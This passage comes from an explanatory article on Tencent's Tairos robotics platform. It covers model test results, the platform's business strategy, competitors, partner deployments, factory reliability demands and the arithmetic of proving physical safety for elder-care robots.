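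Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 completed no tasks. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash completed 40.6% of the reporting tasks and 47.8% of the deliveries. Size may explain part of the gap, since the Tencent model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, but it can't explain all of it. RoboBrain2.0-32B, the other model specialised for robots, also completed no tasks, while Gemma-4-31B, a general model of about the same size, completed some of both kinds.

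The test did not include RxBrain or Tencent's VLA, and the researchers did not adapt any model to the tasks. Still, a VLM that directs someone else's controllers is close to what Tencent wants to offer robot makers. The result counts against the idea that high scores on picture questions carry over to directing controllers.

### Layers against a single model

None of these tests compares the whole layered system with a single model, for instance by running the VLA on the same tasks with and without RxBrain planning above it. In Tencent's real-robot tests, the VLA worked end to end, receiving the instruction for the whole task and controlling the arms without a separate planner. Tencent's best results with physical robots therefore do not depend on the layered design that Zhang recommends.

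RxBrain makes the layers even less distinct. Its developers added a branch that generates movement, also by flow matching, and draws on the part of the model that generates pictures. In 100 trials of each task, the robot set a table 97 times, folded a pair of glasses and put them in their case 95 times, and opened a bin and threw away rubbish 68 times. Its average success rate was 87%, against 82% for π0.5 and 68% for π0.

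By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap like the one over π0.5 about one time in ten. RxBrain also learned from extra labels describing the steps in the robot data. Even so, the result favors the single model, because a planner that could move the arms itself did at least as well as a dedicated VLA despite having had no large-scale training on movement. Tencent's own VLA had learned the first two of these tasks on the same type of robot, but the developers left it out of the comparison.

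Speed is the drawback, as one would expect from Zhang's argument. RxBrain at first needed 210 milliseconds for each prediction. The developers cut this to 143, but Zhang considers even 100 milliseconds too slow for a robot in contact with a person.

They also acknowledge that RxBrain's small size may limit it on complex reasoning, detailed pictures and long plans, and that it needs further training for unfamiliar surroundings, tasks or robot bodies. The VLA's developers did not test it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, because they think they still have too little data to claim that it could do them.

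## What Tairos offers robot makers, and how safe Zhang says robots must be

Robotics X and Futian Laboratory launched Tairos on 27 July 2025, at Tencent's forum during WAIC. Zhang said it would supply key software that robot makers and application developers lack. According to Li, robots that had only carried out commands would then be able to perceive the world, plan tasks and make their own decisions.

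### What a robot maker gets

At launch, the platform consisted of the three SLAP3 model types and cloud services for simulation, training and data management. A robot maker can choose which parts to use. KrASIA quotes Zhang as saying that a company already good at perception can just use Tencent's planning or action models.

Developers connect to Tairos through either an SDK, which is ready-made code they build into their own program, or an API, which lets their program send requests to Tencent's models. For example, a museum robot's program could send a visitor's question and a camera picture to the planner, get back an instruction to go to the second hall, and leave the walking to the robot's own controller.

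This works for decisions that can tolerate a network delay. According to *腾讯云姚一兆* (2025), an article that Huanqiu reprinted from China Daily's website and marked as an advertisement, Tencent's audio and video services cut the response time of robots from the manufacturer Dobot to under 100 milliseconds. That is quick for a conversation, but Zhang thinks a similar delay is too long when a robot is touching someone, so the fastest control has to run on the robot itself.

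The platform has grown since then. Tencent's *TAIROS Open Platform for Embodied Intelligence* lists the Hy-Embodied models, software for communication between the parts of a robot, and tools for making maps and text collections. It also lists TairosAgent, a framework for building agents, and an agent called Apexio. In robotics, an agent is software that calls different models as a task proceeds. According to Yangcheng Evening News, TairosAgent and Apexio join the models and the robot's body into one system.

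Another part is the hardware abstraction layer, which lets the same software run on different manufacturers' robots. A developer might write one command to move forward half a metre, and the layer would translate it into the instructions a particular robot's motors need. The layer can't remove physical differences, so a robot without fingers still can't pick up a pill.

### The phone comparison and the cloud business

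Zhang said at the launch that Tencent wanted to partner with robot manufacturers. He told 36Kr that the goal was to grow the robotics industry as fast as possible and that Tairos was not meant to make a profit. He described investment in robotics companies as another way to grow the industry, though he does not handle the deals himself.

A year later Zhang predicted, according to Wei, that the robot industry would split as phones did between iOS and Android, or computers between Mac and Windows. Some companies would develop everything themselves, as Apple does, while others would share a platform, as phone makers share Android. Tencent has chosen to supply a shared platform.

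The comparison helps explain the strategy, but robots differ from each other far more than phones do. App developers can assume that a phone has a touchscreen, while robot software may have to work with two legs or four wheels, and with a hand or a simple gripper. Tencent's models also needed extra training data for particular jobs, so a robot maker can't expect to get a working machine just by installing Tairos.

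Google gives away the basic Android system and earns money from advertising and its app store. Tencent could similarly offer Tairos for free and earn money from cloud computing. KrASIA notes that many robotics start-ups lack the computing power to train models, and that demand for computing power should stay strong whichever robot makers succeed.

Tencent's sales material supports this reading. In November 2025, Yao Yizhao, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, presented Tairos alongside the company's processor clusters, storage and model-training service. In January 2026, Robotics X announced a partnership with the robot maker Unitree, for which Tencent Cloud supplied computing and network services, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Technology and Tencent Robotics X Lab Form a Strategic Partnership*. In July 2026, Tencent announced a cloud service called Embodied-AI-as-a-Service.

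Tencent Cloud also makes its own deals with robot companies. In October 2026 it agreed with Qiyuan to develop personal robots for consumers, according to TMTPost's *启元机器人与腾讯云达成战略合作* (2026). A November agreement with ViTai Robotics covers computing and model services, according to Gasgoo's *ViTai Robotics and Tencent Cloud establish strategic partnership focusing on embodied AI* (2026).

Zhang may well be right that Tairos itself isn't meant to make money. Tencent could run it at a loss and still benefit, because a larger robotics industry would buy more computing. His aim of fast growth therefore mostly aligns with the company's commercial interest.

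They could diverge if a robot maker wanted to move to another cloud provider. Tencent has released several of the models openly, including RxBrain and the VLA, which should make leaving easier. A more neutral option is AIRSEAI, an open-source framework meant to connect different robots and models. A Shenzhen research institute contributed it in August 2026 to a foundation that no single robotics company owns, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* (2026).

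### Was it the first?

Tencent called Tairos the first software platform in China to provide large models, development tools and data services for embodied intelligence in modular form. KrASIA's *Tencent ups its AI game with a flurry of releases* (2025) shortens this to "the first of its kind in China" and attributes the claim to marketing.

The shorter version is hard to defend because the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center released Hui Si Kai Wu on 12 March 2025, more than four months earlier. The Beijing News' *First in World! A 'Robot Brain' Capable of Autonomous Decision-Making* (2025) calls it the world's first general embodied intelligence platform. The developers presented it as one brain that could run several robots. At the launch, robots using it sorted industrial parts, built with blocks, cleared a desk and packed goods.

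SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, unveiled its Wuneng platform the same day Tencent launched Tairos. SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, said Wuneng would help embodied AI firms bring their products into the real world, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng* (2025).

Tencent's full claim could still be true, because it specifies a "modular" platform that offers models, tools and data together. But that claim is about how the software is packaged, and the idea of one supplier providing the brain for many robots was already public.

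Competition has grown since. The online retailer JD.com offers JoyInside, which lets robots hold conversations, recognize emotions and retain long-term memories. JD said in 2025 that more than a dozen manufacturers were using it. Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics company, is also trying to give different robots the same brain, for use in places such as factories and pharmacies, according to Wu (2026) in *What if robots could share the same brain?*.

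### Companies that want a single model

36Kr objected that some robot companies prefer a single VLA to the modular design. In KrASIA's English version, Zhang agreed that companies able to build their own end-to-end models were "not our target customers".

This is a reasonable answer for a supplier, since such companies need Tencent least, but it doesn't show that modules work better. It could also leave Tencent with the customers whose own software is weakest.

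In practice the division is less strict. Dobot has its own model, DobotWAM, which averaged 99.25% on four sets of simulated tasks, according to a strongly promotional Wenhui Daily article, *腾讯×越疆* (2026). Dobot still worked with Tencent to put Tencent's VLA on a factory line. It was as much a hardware supplier as a customer, because Tencent had chosen Dobot's X-Trainer robot as one of its standard machines for industrial tests.

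Tencent's 2026 VLA also makes Tairos useful to companies that want an end-to-end model but can't build one, even if they don't accept Zhang's argument for layers.

### Partners and documented uses

Zheng reported in July 2025 that Dobot, Leju, EngineAI and Unitree were already using Tairos in their robots. A year later, Yangcheng Evening News named AgiBot, Noetix and Huayan as further partners, along with Bosch, the glass maker Lens Technology, and sites in Jingdezhen and Dunhuang. The newspaper said only that Robotics X had explored uses with them, which could mean anything from a demonstration to regular work.

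Four uses have more detail behind them.

| Place | Robot | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Mogao Caves Digital Exhibition Center, Dunhuang | Unitree G1 | Directs visitors and explains Dunhuang culture, on trial |
| Guoling Law Firm, Shanghai | Unitree G1 | Tells showroom visitors about the firm's history |
| EngineAI's flagship store, Shenzhen | EngineAI PM01 | Assists shoppers |
| A cosmetics factory, Shanghai | Dobot X-Trainer | Fits droppers and assembles bottles |

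The Dunhuang robot, Xiao Mo, is the best documented of the guides. Tencent supplies planning and perception models, and Unitree and its partners build them into the robot. The partners call Xiao Mo China's first humanoid museum guide to run on an embodied foundation model. Gasgoo's account includes no figures for how many visitors the robot has served, how often it makes mistakes or how often staff have to help.

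The first three jobs are real uses, but they consist mainly of talking to people and showing them around. They provide little evidence about whether the models can handle objects, and none about whether they can support a person's weight. Of the four jobs, only the cosmetics line tests skilled handling.

### What factories will accept

Zhang told reporters in July 2026 that robots can start work before they are perfect. Some factories handle few types of object in fairly orderly surroundings, so a model trained on general data needs relatively little extra data to adapt. Small errors in force also matter less there. He told Yicai that many industrial objects, apart from glass and other fragile things, don't need a delicate grip.

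Liu Min, who runs Bosch's robotics business in China, said a factory robot must finish each cycle within 6 seconds and get more than 99% right. Otherwise, Wei reports, factories won't pay for it.

A robot that runs one cycle every 6 seconds makes 600 attempts an hour, so a small difference in its success rate greatly changes how often somebody has to intervene.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
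|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | Nearly 17 hours |

Dobot and Tencent reported a success rate of over 95% on the cosmetics line. If the true figure is close to 95%, the robot would fail about five times as often as Bosch's minimum allows. Wenhui Daily does not give the number of attempts or the cycle time, so it is hard to say how close the system is to ordinary factory use.

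AgiBot has reported a much better result. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the company, said its robots handled more than 60,000 items in six days on a line in Nanchang with a 99.99% success rate, which means about six failures. However, this came after three or four months of running on the line, and Yao still described humanoids in manufacturing as experimental. One robot working around the clock would have had to handle an item about every 8.6 seconds, but several robots sharing the work could each have been slower.

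Speed and durability are wider problems. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, said in January 2026 that its latest factory humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. Liu Peichao, Dobot's chief executive, doubts that current humanoids can last the 50,000 hours that industry generally expects. Yao said some robotic hands need repairs after one or two weeks of collecting data.

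So Zhang's standard holds if "imperfect" means that a robot can do only a few jobs and needs help to learn them, but not if it means that factories will tolerate frequent failures.

### Before the brick phone

Zhang was more cautious about the state of the industry in 2025. He told Zheng that embodied intelligence had not had its "iPhone moment", meaning a breakthrough product. It had not even reached the stage of the first brick-sized mobile phones, which many people used even though they were expensive, whereas most humanoids were still for research, development and data collection. But he had no doubt that humanoids would enter every household in his lifetime.

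His test is whether people pay for robots to do useful work despite their faults. There was some sign of this by mid-2026. Dobot said it had delivered more than 40 million yuan worth of embodied-intelligence products in six months, over twice its revenue from them in all of 2025. But manufacturing accounted for only a little over 10 million of the more than 60 million yuan in outstanding orders, and Zhang still said in July 2026 that large-scale use had not really begun.

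Others in the field expect a breakthrough within a few years. In August 2026 Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the "ChatGPT moment" for robots was at least two to three years away and that the bottleneck lay in the last few centimetres, according to NetEase's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expects that moment in about five years, according to Yicai's *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*. These forecasts are about a jump in ability, which could come well before a product that ordinary households buy.

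### What "100%" safety could mean

Zhang wants both the bodies and the intelligence of home robots to guarantee "100%" safety. He told Yicai that physical contact with people allows no mistakes, especially in elder care. Wang similarly called safety the industry's biggest challenge in 2025, particularly at close range in homes, and expected factories and businesses to adopt humanoids first, according to Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025).

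The contrast with factories confuses reliability, which is how often a robot completes its task, with safety, which is how rarely it hurts anyone. A home robot that often fails to fold a shirt may still be safe. A factory robot that works beside people also has to be safe, however well it assembles bottles.

Testing can put an upper limit on the risk that a robot will injure someone, but it can't prove that the risk is zero. If the chance of injury each time a robot helps someone is *p*, the chance of completing *n* assists without an injury is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the risk is below *p*, engineers need about 3/*p* assists with no injuries.

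Showing that the risk of injury is below one in a million per assist would require about 3 million injury-free assists. With 100 robots each helping people 20 times a day, that would take just over four years. Even if the risk were exactly one in a million, 10,000 such robots would injure about 73 people a year.

It is more practical to read "100%" as a set of limits that the robot must never exceed, whatever its large models output. Engineers could cap the robot's speed and force, then directly test those caps and what it does when a sensor fails or the power goes out.

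But elder care requires a lot of force. Supporting a third of the weight of a 60-kilogram person takes about 200 newtons. Spread over 100 square centimetres, roughly the area of a palm, that is 2 newtons per square centimetre. If the same force goes through one square centimetre of fingertip, the pressure is 100 times as high. The limit therefore has to depend on where and how the robot is touching someone, which is a good reason for Zhang's emphasis on combining touch, force and vision. Stopping isn't always safe, because a robot that lets go when something breaks may drop the person.

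### Xiaowu and Xiaoliu

Tencent is exploring these problems with its own robots. In 2024, Robotics X unveiled Xiaowu ("Little Five"), a wheeled-legged elder-care robot. Its successor, Xiaoliu ("Little Six"), first appeared in public on 17 July 2026, according to East Money's *腾讯Robotics X实验室新一代示范性机器人“小六”首次公开亮相* (2026). Tencent calls Xiaoliu a demonstration robot, so building it does not necessarily conflict with the plan to leave commercial hardware to others.

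Xiaoliu moves its joints with cables that work somewhat like tendons, a design that can keep heavy motors out of the moving parts of an arm. A lighter arm is safer in a collision because, at the same speed, halving the moving mass halves the energy. Tencent says the robot can be around people safely and moves in a human-like way, but reports of its launch include no measurements of contact force or collisions.

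Xiaoliu's main demonstrated skill is massage. Robotics X built a system to record force, touch and vision during massage, then used reinforcement learning to teach the robot the path of the hands and the pressure. According to Yangcheng Evening News, it reproduces both precisely.

Massage is a sensible place to start. The robot has to touch the person, but the person is usually lying or sitting still, and engineers can set a maximum pressure beforehand. Catching somebody who stumbles is much harder, so being good at massage is only weak evidence that a robot could do it.

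Zhang says elder care is among the hardest uses Tencent is considering, and he would like more companies to work on it. He plans to put Xiaoliu into real settings such as care homes so that his team can improve it. Tencent says it has already tested its 2026 models in elder-care services, but it does not name the robot or the place, or give the results.

### Rules and liability

At the 2025 and 2026 conferences, Zhang discussed safety as the prevention of physical injury. In press accounts of his remarks, he does not mention regulation, legal liability or wider risks from AI.

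China's industry ministry released a first system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, including safety protocols, on 28 February 2026, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In Hong Kong, experts told The Standard in 2026 that robot dogs on pavements had exposed a legal gap over who is responsible for accidents.

A platform like Tairos would make that question harder. If a care robot hurts someone, the cause might be Tencent's planner, the manufacturer's controller, or the software that connects them.
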